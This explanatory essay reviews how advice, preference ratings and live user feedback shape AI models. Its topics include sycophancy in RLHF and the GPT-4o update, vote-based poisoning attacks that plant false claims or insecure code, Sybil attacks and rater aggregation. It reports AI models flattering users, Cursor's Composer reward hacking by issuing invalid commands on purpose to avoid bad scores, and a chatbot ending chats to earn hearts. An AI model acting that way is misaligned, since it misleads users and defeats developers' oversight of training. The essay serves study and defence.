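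A hint from a source with stated accuracy r should change the log odds of the hinted answer by log(3r/(1 − r)). This is because the source names that answer with probability r if it is correct and (1 − r)/3 if it is wrong, since there are three wrong options. The change is zero at 25 per cent accuracy, which is pure guessing, and negative below that. At 0 per cent, the hint rules the answer out.

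Guo and colleagues ran this test on two of the models, and both moved towards the hinted answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero. When the stated accuracy rose from 5 to 95 per cent, the log-odds should have risen by 5.89, but they rose by only 1.46 in one model and 0.40 in the other. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still moved both models towards the hinted answer by about 0.44 on average, enough to turn an even chance into about 61 per cent. Explicit warnings not to trust a quoted passage weakened its effect but didn't remove it. Both models did move away from an answer when the professor said it was not correct. They could follow an explicit denial, but they didn't infer that an endorsement from a source with zero accuracy should also count against an answer.

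These models have only about two to four billion parameters, and larger ones may reason better about a source that is always wrong. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from stronger models. It tested six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on three tasks: finding a safe download among infected websites, picking the best deal among online listings that included a scam, and choosing which of four code changes would repair a security flaw. A second model, the outside adviser, knew the right answer and had secret orders either to help or to mislead.

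Without advice, the models succeeded about 71 per cent of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91 per cent, and malicious advice lowered it by about 41 percentage points. A model's success without advice hardly predicted its success under malicious advice. There were only 4 website tasks and 10 of each of the other two kinds, so the results for individual models are rough. Opus 4.8, for example, lost 75 points on the websites and 10 on the code. The average fall is still large enough to take seriously.

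When Robinson and colleagues asked the same models to rate how useful the advised action would be, the models generally rated good advice above zero and bad advice below it, but they often followed the bad advice anyway. This agrees with what Wu and colleagues saw in the adverts. Robinson and colleagues therefore built a procedure that makes the model use its own ratings. It asks the model to rate each piece of advice and keeps a running estimate of how useful the adviser has been. It then decides whether to listen by comparing this with an estimate of how well the model would do alone. With this procedure, the models performed roughly as well under malicious advice as they did with no advice, and they kept most of the benefit of good advice. The procedure relies on the model being able to judge the advice for itself, as it can with a second-hand car listing or a piece of code. When the model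 can't check a claim independently, its rating will depend largely on what it learned from earlier sources.

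## Learning from users' ratings

After pretraining, most developers also train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A paid worker reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, or a user clicks a thumbs-up during a chat. Developers call records of these choices preference data. Web text gives a model many characters it could imitate, and preference data help determine which of them it imitates when it answers the public, so it matters a good deal who does the rating.

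### From comparisons to behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer samples two answers, y and y′, to a prompt x, and a rater chooses one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, usually another language model altered to give each answer a single number, r(x, y). The fitting normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which relates the numbers to the choices:

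P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and the answer with the higher reward becomes more likely to be chosen as the difference in rewards grows. Suppose 100 people compare an answer that corrects a user's mistake with one that agrees with the mistake, and 75 prefer the correction. The best fit then makes the correction's reward higher by log(75/25), or about 1.10.

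Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this step as

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y))

π_base is the probability of an answer before this training, and β measures how strongly the training changes that probability. If the model gave the two answers equally often before training and β is 2, it will give the correction 90 per cent of the time afterwards.

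Now suppose somebody who wants the model to agree with the mistake opens 60 accounts and votes from each. The correction loses by 75 votes to 85, its advantage in reward becomes log(75/85), or about −0.13, and the model gives it only 44 per cent of the time. Nothing in the formula refers to the rater, so a vote cast in bad faith counts as much as a considered one. In pooled data each record consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, so 85 votes from 26 people have the same effect as 85 votes from 85 people.

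### How a slight preference grows

This can go wrong even when the raters are sincere. If 55 out of 100 prefer the answer that agrees with the mistake, its advantage in reward is only 0.20. But with β at 5, a model that used to give the two answers equally often will agree with the mistake 73 per cent of the time. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that a model flatters users or agrees with them when it should correct them.

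Shapira and his co-authors work out when training has this effect. For weak training pressure, the condition is that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. A model that almost never agrees with a particular error is fairly safe, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. Training may also not have this effect even when most raters usually prefer agreement, because a few corrections that raters strongly prefer can outweigh many that they slightly disfavor.

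To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion or an unwarranted challenge from the user. For each one, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with publicly available reward models based on ratings. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of candidates made the model agree with errors more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. Commercial developers may use different reward models, so the proportion for ChatGPT or Claude could be higher or lower.

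### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a serious problem of this kind with its main product, ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

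OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains the mechanism in more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weighting of these signals shapes the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

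Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but two points higher on the users' signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 higher, so training starts to favor flattery even though nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

OpenAI published no weights and called its diagnosis an "early assessment", so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The first account mentions thumbs data as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, but the second presents it as new in this update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which reprints a New York Times investigation, dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, when OpenAI's leaders received a series of puzzling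 emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The April signal therefore probably made an existing tendency worse.

OpenAI used its users' approval both to train the model and to check it before release. In A/B tests, a small group of users got the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it went with the users. According to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled when the tests showed that users kept coming back. If people tend to approve of flattery, their approval in these tests can't reveal what went wrong in training.

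*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes another weakness of A/B tests. People adjust what they ask to the model they are using, so a model can raise its average score by encouraging requests it already handles well. For instance, a warmer chatbot might get more thumbs-ups because people chat with it more about personal matters, even if it doesn't answer any given question better.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good. Sycophancy has persisted since the episode, at OpenAI and elsewhere. In figures that Anthropic published in 2026, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, Claude was sycophantic in 25 per cent of its conversations about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

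### Are friendly users poor teachers?

OpenAI does not mention an attack in either of its accounts. The ratings came from customers, most of whom presumably meant them. A reader might conclude that the public likes flattery and will teach it to any model trained on public ratings.

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports two experiments in which people who had received sycophantic answers were more likely to think they were in the right, and less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour. They were also more likely to say they would use the model again. A company that treats return visits as a sign of quality would count these people as satisfied customers.

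But the preference is much weaker in the data that developers train on. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human choices between answers. Their automated grader rated how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic gathered from crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which covers five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. The preference was also often strongest where the user was right, which is when a rater ought to favour agreement.

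The exceptions are the dangerous cases. When the user had made an invalid claim about morality or other people, raters favoured validation by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while those in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less validating answer. So a model can learn good or bad lessons from ratings of answers to the same kind of claim, depending on who rates and what they think they are doing. Someone voting on a website may choose the answer they enjoy more, whereas a worker on a project about values may be thinking about what a model ought to say.

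Shapira and colleagues conjecture a further reason. Raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, and a rater who wrote the prompt holds any misconception in it, which an independent rater may not share. The results on invalid moral claims fit this conjecture, since Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. The overall results fit less well, because the crowdworkers preferred validation slightly more than Chatbot Arena's users did. The conjecture still matters for products, because a thumbs-up in ChatGPT nearly always comes from the person who asked the question.

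Checking whether raters agree with each other won't necessarily catch such a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may push a whole group's judgements the same way, and the group will then look reliable because its members agree.

Replacing human raters with an automated judge doesn't solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model against grading instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with models trained on instructions that suppressed them. Stressing these values led to inappropriate agreement about three percentage points more often. The researchers had picked the values because they expected them to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before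 the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points. That test involved no training, so ratings can't explain all the flattery that people encounter.

Friendly users, then, can be poor teachers, but mainly on certain subjects. They are least reliable on whether they themselves behaved well, which is also where an outsider's view would help them most.

### Training on live reactions

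Several companies now train directly on what users do with a model's output. How well this works depends largely on whether users can tell that the output is good.

Programmers usually can, at least in part. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests the next change to a program, and its developers train it on which suggestions people accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

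0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to make one only if p is above 25 per cent. The new Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, which means that people accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer bad ones to wave away.

Cursor applies a similar method to Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks, and can release a retrained version every five hours. In the company's own A/B test, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The training also produced reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two cases in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. At first, the system discarded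 any example in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so Composer avoided bad scores by deliberately issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

Jackson and his co-authors argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get something done will notice. This is plausible for an edit that never arrives, but less plausible for code that works and has a security hole. The argument hardly applies to flattery, because flattery pleases the person who would have to complain.

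Shopping is a still simpler case, since the company mainly wants the clicks and purchases themselves, and users need to be right only about what they feel like buying. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the home page of the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Over 30 days, it increased the orders attributed to it by 10.31 per cent and the share of users who came back within a week by 3.73 per cent. In a separate ten-day test, retraining it daily on users' clicks raised the click rate.

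In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used a signal closer to OpenAI's thumbs, the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can add to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers raised the share of hearted messages in the training examples to a tenth. They then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, and trained chatbots on a mixture of this reward and others for helpfulness and safety.

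In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7 per cent and a larger weight raised it by 28 per cent. The first figure is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from about 1 to 19 per cent, and the true margin is probably wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even if one person sent several. The absolute changes were also small, as the 28 per cent rise took the rate from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent of messages.

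Training the chatbot to earn hearts made it worse in other ways. Its helpfulness score, from a reward model based on trained annotators' choices, fell by 4 per cent with the small weight and 16 per cent with the large one. Its tone became bubblier. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and the version with the larger weight began ending chats for no reason. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8 per cent of its answers, up from 0.7, and in a few conversations it said goodbye turn after turn. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and that it sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores because users seldom like being refused.

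Some of the feedback was adversarial. The team tried filtering out examples that rewarded unsafe answers, but this helped little, so they left most of them in and relied on the safety reward to compensate. The safety reward may be enough for dangerous requests, which a safety model can recognise, but it might not help against someone using hearts to spread a false claim that looks harmless.

### Planting a claim by voting

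Ordinary users can't write a chatbot's answers, only vote on them. Many developers have regarded this limit, along with the large number of other voters, as a safeguard. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a hostile user could still plant a false claim. Their hypothetical attacker makes requests that the model sometimes answers with the false claim and sometimes with a true one, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the true ones. The company later trains the model on these votes along with everyone else's.

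They simulated this with 2,000 training examples, 10 per cent of them from the attacker. The claim was about an animal that doesn't exist. In a two-option test, the model chose the false statement about it 5 per cent of the time before training and 51 to 65 per cent of the time afterwards, depending on how the attacker framed the requests. The model's score on a general knowledge benchmark hardly changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem.

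A second experiment targeted false financial news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false story 73 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues had found for pretraining. Share did matter for the 60 accounts that had to outvote 75 honest raters, because those raters were voting on the same pair of answers. Hardly anyone else will ever rate an answer about an imaginary animal, so the attacker's votes there meet almost no opposition.

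The attack has serious limits, however. The results come from models with seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and mostly from tests with two options. When Hillel's team asked open-ended questions about the animal or the news, the model generally went back to its original answers, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40 per cent of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16 per cent of the time. Insecure code was the exception, as the original 200 poisoned examples were enough to make the model write code that skipped a security check in 60 per cent of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suspect that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned.

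The training method also made a large difference. The main results used KTO, which learns from single approvals and disapprovals without a separate reward model. With DPO, which learns directly from pairs of answers, the model chose the false claim about the animal in 11 per cent of two-option tests and gave it in 5 per cent of open answers. The paper calls this comparable to the main result, which overstates the similarity, and doesn't make clear whether the 11 per cent is the full rate or the increase over the untrained model. These results suggest that votes can change what a small model treats as fact. Nobody has shown that one user could do this to a large commercial chatbot, whose developer may also limit how many votes it accepts from each account.

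### Raters with a stake in the result

A rater can also distort the training without wanting the model to say anything false, because anyone who expects to live with the result has a reason to exaggerate. The same problem arises in voting. Suppose a voting rule picks a winner from voters' rankings of three or more options, and each option can win under some set of rankings. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any such rule either lets one voter decide every outcome or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. For example, someone whose favorite candidate has no chance may vote for whichever of the two leaders they dislike less.

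In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply this to language models. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Existing methods are not strategyproof. In a chatbot version of the paper's example, Anna cares only about frankness and Ben only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on frankness and 0 on warmth. If both report honestly, A wins by a total of 1.0 to 0.75. But Anna can pretend to dislike warmth as much as Ben likes it, by consistently voting against warm answers. This cancels out his preference, so B wins by 0.75 to 0.5 and Ben gets an answer with no warmth.

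In the worst case the damage is much greater. Kleine Buening and his co-authors prove that under one published method, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the benefit the group could have had. They also prove that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method will in some situations achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total benefit, which is 5 per cent for 20 raters. This limit comes from the voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed answers. Everyone else may hate what that rater likes, or both answers may be useless.

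They settle for a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and then, for each quality, such as warmth, takes the median of the raters' weights instead of adding them up. If three raters give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the median is 0.4, and it stays at 0.4 if the third rater claims 100. To allow for uncertainty, the method judges each possible model by the worst estimate that the data reasonably permit. As each rater makes more comparisons, the possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero.

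The proof requires that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known qualities, and that the developer can adjust each quality independently. Real preferences are probably not that simple. The proof also covers only one rater misreporting alone, so it gives no protection against someone who controls more than half of the accounts and can therefore set the median. The paper's case for the method is mathematical and includes no trial on an actual chatbot.

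The amount of data the method needs may be the greater obstacle. One part of the error bound is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep that part the same. An app instead gets its feedback from millions of people who each click now and then. The method would therefore suit a small panel of patient raters better than the general public. The developer would also have to record who cast each vote, which pooled preference data leave out. The method would do nothing about a rater who honestly prefers to be told that he is right, because he has no need to lie.

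## Why the data alone cannot show whom to trust

Even if a developer records who cast each vote, that record cannot by itself show which raters are reliable. It shows which raters agree with one another, and how often, across thousands of items. Since the 1970s, statisticians have developed methods that recover a surprising amount from votes alone. But the votes always fit two opposite accounts of who is reliable equally well, and choosing between them takes some outside information or assumption.

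### Estimating the answers and the raters together

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, compiled patient records from observations that contained mistakes, without true answers to check them against. One could count each observer's mistakes if the true answers were known, and work out the most probable answers if each observer's error rate were known. Since neither is known, Dawid and Skene estimate both at once.

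The model describes how raters produce labels. Suppose each message is either abusive or acceptable, a share b of messages is abusive, and rater i labels any message correctly with probability pᵢ. The full version gives each rater a separate error rate for each true label, since a rater may catch all the abuse but also flag acceptable messages. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the key assumption is that raters' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. This means that if one rater gets a message wrong, the others are no more likely to get it wrong.

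Toloka's software documentation page *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* describes the fitting procedure, which alternates between two steps. The first step estimates the probability of each true label from the raters' answers and their current error rates. The second re-estimates the error rates from those label estimates. A programmer might start with the majority's answer on each item and repeat the steps until the estimates stop changing.

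*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that the resulting labels are those of a weighted vote. In the simple version with two labels, a rater's vote has weight log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the probability that the rater is right. The weight is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90 per cent of the time, 0.41 for one who is right 60 per cent of the time, zero for one who guesses, and −2.20 for one who is right 10 per cent of the time. One rater at 90 per cent therefore outweighs five at 60 per cent.

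Agreement can reveal accuracy because accurate raters agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. To make this exact, let wᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for a guesser and −1 for one who is always wrong. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is

cᵢⱼ = wᵢwⱼ

Three raters give three such equations, and together these imply

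w₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose Ann and Bob agree on 74 per cent of items, Ann and Cem on 66 per cent, and Bob and Cem on 62 per cent. Subtracting each pair's rate of disagreement from its rate of agreement gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If w is the rate at which a rater is right minus the rate at which they are wrong, Ann's w² is 0.64. Her w could be 0.8, in which case Ann is right 90 per cent of the time, Bob 80 per cent and Cem 70 per cent. It could also be −0.8, in which case they are right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. The votes determine how far each rater's accuracy is from 50 per cent, but not whether it is above or below.

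### Two readings of the same votes

More data can't remove this ambiguity. Under the model, the probability of the labels that one message received is

b × ∏ₐ pᵢ × ∏ₙ (1 − pᵢ) + (1 − b) × ∏ₐ (1 − pᵢ) × ∏ₙ pᵢ

where ∏ₐ multiplies over the raters who called the message abusive and ∏ₙ over those who called it acceptable. The part before the plus sign covers the case in which the message really is abusive, and the part after it the case in which it isn't. Now replace every pᵢ with 1 − pᵢ, and b with 1 − b. The two parts swap places and their sum stays the same. This is true of every message, so it is true of the whole dataset, however large. Flipping all the true labels, every rater's accuracy and the base rate gives an account that fits exactly as well. The full version of the model has the same symmetry, and with three possible labels there are six equivalent accounts.

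When Dawid and Skene published their method, nobody knew under what conditions the data determine the model's parameters, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021). Later researchers, some using tensor algebra, proved that the data often do determine them. No such proof can remove the symmetry, so each must either rely on an added assumption or show only that the answer is unique apart from the names of the labels.

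Suppose six of ten raters always contradict the other four. The recorded votes are equally probable whether the six are 90 per cent accurate and the four 10 per cent, or the reverse. A majority vote would favour the six, but only because it assumes that larger groups are more often right.

Now suppose someone independently checks one message and finds that the six were right about it. If the six are the accurate ones, the chance of this result is 0.9¹⁰, because six good raters were right and four bad ones were wrong. If the four are the accurate ones, it is 0.1¹⁰. The check therefore favours the six by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. Someone who had thought the odds were a million to one against the six would now have to put them at about 3,500 to one in their favour.

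That figure assumes that the raters err independently, and the example gives a reason to doubt this. Ten independent raters with these accuracies would split cleanly into the same two camps on only about 35 per cent of messages. If they split this way every time, the accurate ones may be nearly perfect and the others nearly always wrong, or the six may be copying one person and the four another. If they are copying, the verified message tests only two people and favours the six by 9², or 81 to one, which is still good evidence but much weaker than billions to one.

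Raters who behave well only on checked items do more damage. Managers of online work often mix in questions whose answers they already know, called gold questions. Workers may learn to recognise these because the questions repeat, look easier than the rest or circulate in a forum. Suppose the hostile camp recognises the gold questions and answers them as carefully as honest raters would. All ten raters then do well on them, and the result is equally probable whichever camp is hostile. A hundred more gold questions would not help identify the hostile camp, even though the two camps would still contradict each other about everything else. Dawid and Skene's model cannot represent such raters, since it gives each rater the same accuracy on checked and unchecked items. Scoring accounts by their past behaviour has the same weakness if a troll can behave well until people trust the account.

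### The same problem in value learning

This ambiguity is worse for a machine that learns values from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a reward function, a numerical measure of how much people want each outcome, from what they do. It must therefore assume how people turn their wishes into actions. They do this imperfectly, since they forget things, procrastinate, and let irrelevant numbers affect the price they will pay.

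Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the problem into two unknowns. R is the person's reward function. The planner, p, stands for all their rationality and irrationality, and it turns a reward function into a policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The observer can see only the result, π = p(R). For any planner there is an opposite one, −p, which responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative:

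(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Giving this opposite planner the opposite reward cancels out both changes:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A woman who always takes the stairs may want exercise and act sensibly to get it, or she may loathe exercise and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. Both accounts predict that she will take the stairs tomorrow, in every building. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows the whole policy, so more observations would not resolve the ambiguity. What she wants (R) corresponds to the true labels in Dawid and Skene's model, and how she acts on it (p) corresponds to the raters' accuracies. As before, flipping both leaves the observed behavior unchanged.

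Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine can't rule out the perverse account by preferring the simplest theory that fits, as scientists regularly do under the principle known as Occam's razor. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Most people would call the perverse account needlessly complicated, but its program needs little more than the program for the sensible account plus two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple.

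Other strange accounts seem simpler than the sensible one. The woman might want nothing and act purely from habit, or she might want, at each moment, only to do exactly what she is doing. Either account is barely longer than a list of her actions. A sensible account must also say how far each action falls short of what she wanted. For example, it must specify how much an irrelevant number raises the price she would pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. A machine that gave more weight to simpler accounts would therefore tend not to choose the sensible one.

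The mirror-image result is proven, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is more complex, and their arguments for this are qualitative. One is that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, so an account of someone's rationality includes choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. The proof requires a programming language in which a minus sign takes little code, as it does in ordinary languages. The proof alone is cause for concern, because a machine that settled on −R would work towards whatever the person least wanted.

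Yet people infer each other's wishes all day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. One might be that people act on their wishes more often than against them, which serves the same purpose as assuming that most raters do better than chance. Researchers often assume something stronger, that people usually choose the better option and otherwise slip at random. This can mislead a machine when the slips all go one way. For example, if someone keeps postponing a visit to the dentist, the machine would infer that they want toothache.

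It is also harder to find anything like the one verified message. The machine could ask the woman whether she likes exercise, but her answer is more behaviour, and someone who reliably acts against her own wishes might also misreport them. To rely on her answer, the machine would have to assume that people are mostly sincere about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann add that what people say about their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

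### What an honest majority would settle

For labels, a fairly weak assumption is enough to show whom to trust. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three that researchers usually add to the simple version of Dawid and Skene's model: that every rater is right at least half the time, that the average accuracy is at least one half, or that one particular rater is right at least half the time.

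These assumptions can give different results for the ten raters. Average accuracy is 58 per cent if the six are accurate and 42 per cent if the four are, so assuming that the average beats chance favours the six. Assuming that one named rater beats chance favours whichever group that person belongs to. The assumption that every rater beats chance fits neither interpretation, because in both some raters are right only 10 per cent of the time. Software that used this assumption would have to account for the disagreement another way, perhaps by treating some of the raters as guessers.

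Knowing the base rate can also help. If the six call 5 per cent of messages abusive and the four call the other 95 per cent abusive, anyone who knows that most messages on the site are harmless can tell which group to believe. But that knowledge comes from outside the votes, and it doesn't help when the two labels are equally common.

It is reasonable to assume an honest majority among workers whom a company has hired separately and paid for careful work. The assumption is less safe on an open website, where a majority of accounts may not be a majority of people. In the example, the four can outnumber the six by opening three more accounts. With seven raters at 10 per cent and six at 90, the average accuracy falls to 47 per cent, so assuming that it is at least 50 now leads to trusting the wrong camp. The verified message would still favour the six, because opening accounts doesn't make the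 four right about it.

### Why a system can't count its own users

In a Sybil attack, one person or organisation poses as many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether a network of computers could prevent this without a central authority to certify identities. Douceur was thinking of file-sharing and storage networks, which keep copies of data on several machines in case one fails or cheats. The copies give no protection if all of those machines belong to the same attacker.

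Without an authority, a member can test newcomers directly or rely on other members to vouch for them. A direct test must set a task that is harder for one participant posing as two than for two separate participants, such as solving a difficult computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur shows that an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as 50 members. The tests must also run at the same time. Otherwise an attacker with a single ordinary computer can pass them one after another under as many names as it likes.

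Vouching doesn't solve the problem. If the network admits anyone whom ten existing members vouch for, ten colluding members can admit an unlimited number of fakes. Even a weak attacker working alone can acquire several identities if members test newcomers at different times. It can pass the test of one group of ten under one name, then that of another group under a second name, and so on. In a network with 1,000 honest members, it could acquire 100 identities.

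A network could rule out all this only if its members had nearly equal resources, everyone tested everyone else at the same time, and the network required more vouchers than it had faulty members. Douceur argues that no large system can meet these conditions.

He also points out that some networks described as having no authority implicitly depend on one. One storage system identified its members partly by their internet addresses, so its security depended on the organisation that allocates addresses. A change to the address system made to protect privacy could have undermined that security. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that asks for a phone number with each account relies on phone companies to make numbers scarce.

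*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for an authority to ensure that each person gets only one identity, and that in practice this takes manual or face-to-face checks, which may be expensive. Even perfect checks would establish only how many people are voting, and the four dishonest raters in the example could all be real people with verified identities.

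### When most of the data is bad

These results are about learners that start with only unverified material. A small amount of trusted judgement can help a learner a great deal, even if most of the sources are hostile. The results don't show that trust must come from a large authority, or that a designer has to vet every source.

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) imagine a manager who uses raters to help pick out the best items from a large collection, such as student essays or product reviews. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, where α may be well below one half. The rest may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. Each rater scores a limited number of randomly assigned items, and the manager scores a few herself.

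When reliable raters are in the minority, a manager choosing among recipes has to score some of them herself. Suppose a third of the raters honestly think recipes 1 to 3 are the best of nine. Attackers can form two more groups of the same size, which favour recipes 4 to 6 and 7 to 9 and otherwise copy the honest group's pattern of agreement and occasional error. All three groups then look equally coherent, and the manager needs a few scores of her own to tell which one is honest.

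The method assumes that reliable raters broadly agree about which items are better, and so form one large cluster. If they make up a fifth of all raters, there can be at most five separate clusters of that size, and the manager needs to compare only those clusters with her own scores. In practice two raters will hardly ever have scored the same items, so the clusters are not directly visible. The method therefore estimates each rater's favourites, giving priority to estimates in which many raters have similar favourites. It assigns every rater the same number of favourites, so that a spammer can't gain influence by giving top marks to half of the collection when honest raters give them to only a tenth.

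Steinhardt and his co-authors prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the selected items will have an average quality within ε of the best possible selection. If β is the share of items that the manager wants to keep, this takes on the order of

1/(βα³ε⁴) scores from each rater, and log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) from the manager

Neither number depends on how many raters there are, if the number of items grows in proportion. The formulas omit constants, so they show how the work grows but not how many hours it takes. If the reliable share falls by half, each rater must do about eight times as much work, but the manager's work hardly increases. An attacker can halve the share by opening fake accounts. If 1,000 of 5,000 raters are reliable, adding 5,000 fakes would cut the reliable share from 20% to 10%.

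The manager scores her items after everyone else has finished. This deals with raters who behave well only on gold questions, because they can't know which items she will check when they answer. It also suits tasks without a single right answer, such as translating a paragraph, for which nobody could write gold questions. But it protects only the work she samples from, since a rater who was honest this month may not be next month.

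The proof also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors, which would not hold if they shared a prejudice. In this theorem, a "reliable" rater is one who broadly agrees with the manager about which items are better. That is close to the ordinary meaning of the word if she is a chemist judging chemistry answers. But if she is judging moral advice, the method finds the people who share her moral outlook, and somebody would have to argue separately, perhaps from her record, that her outlook is good.

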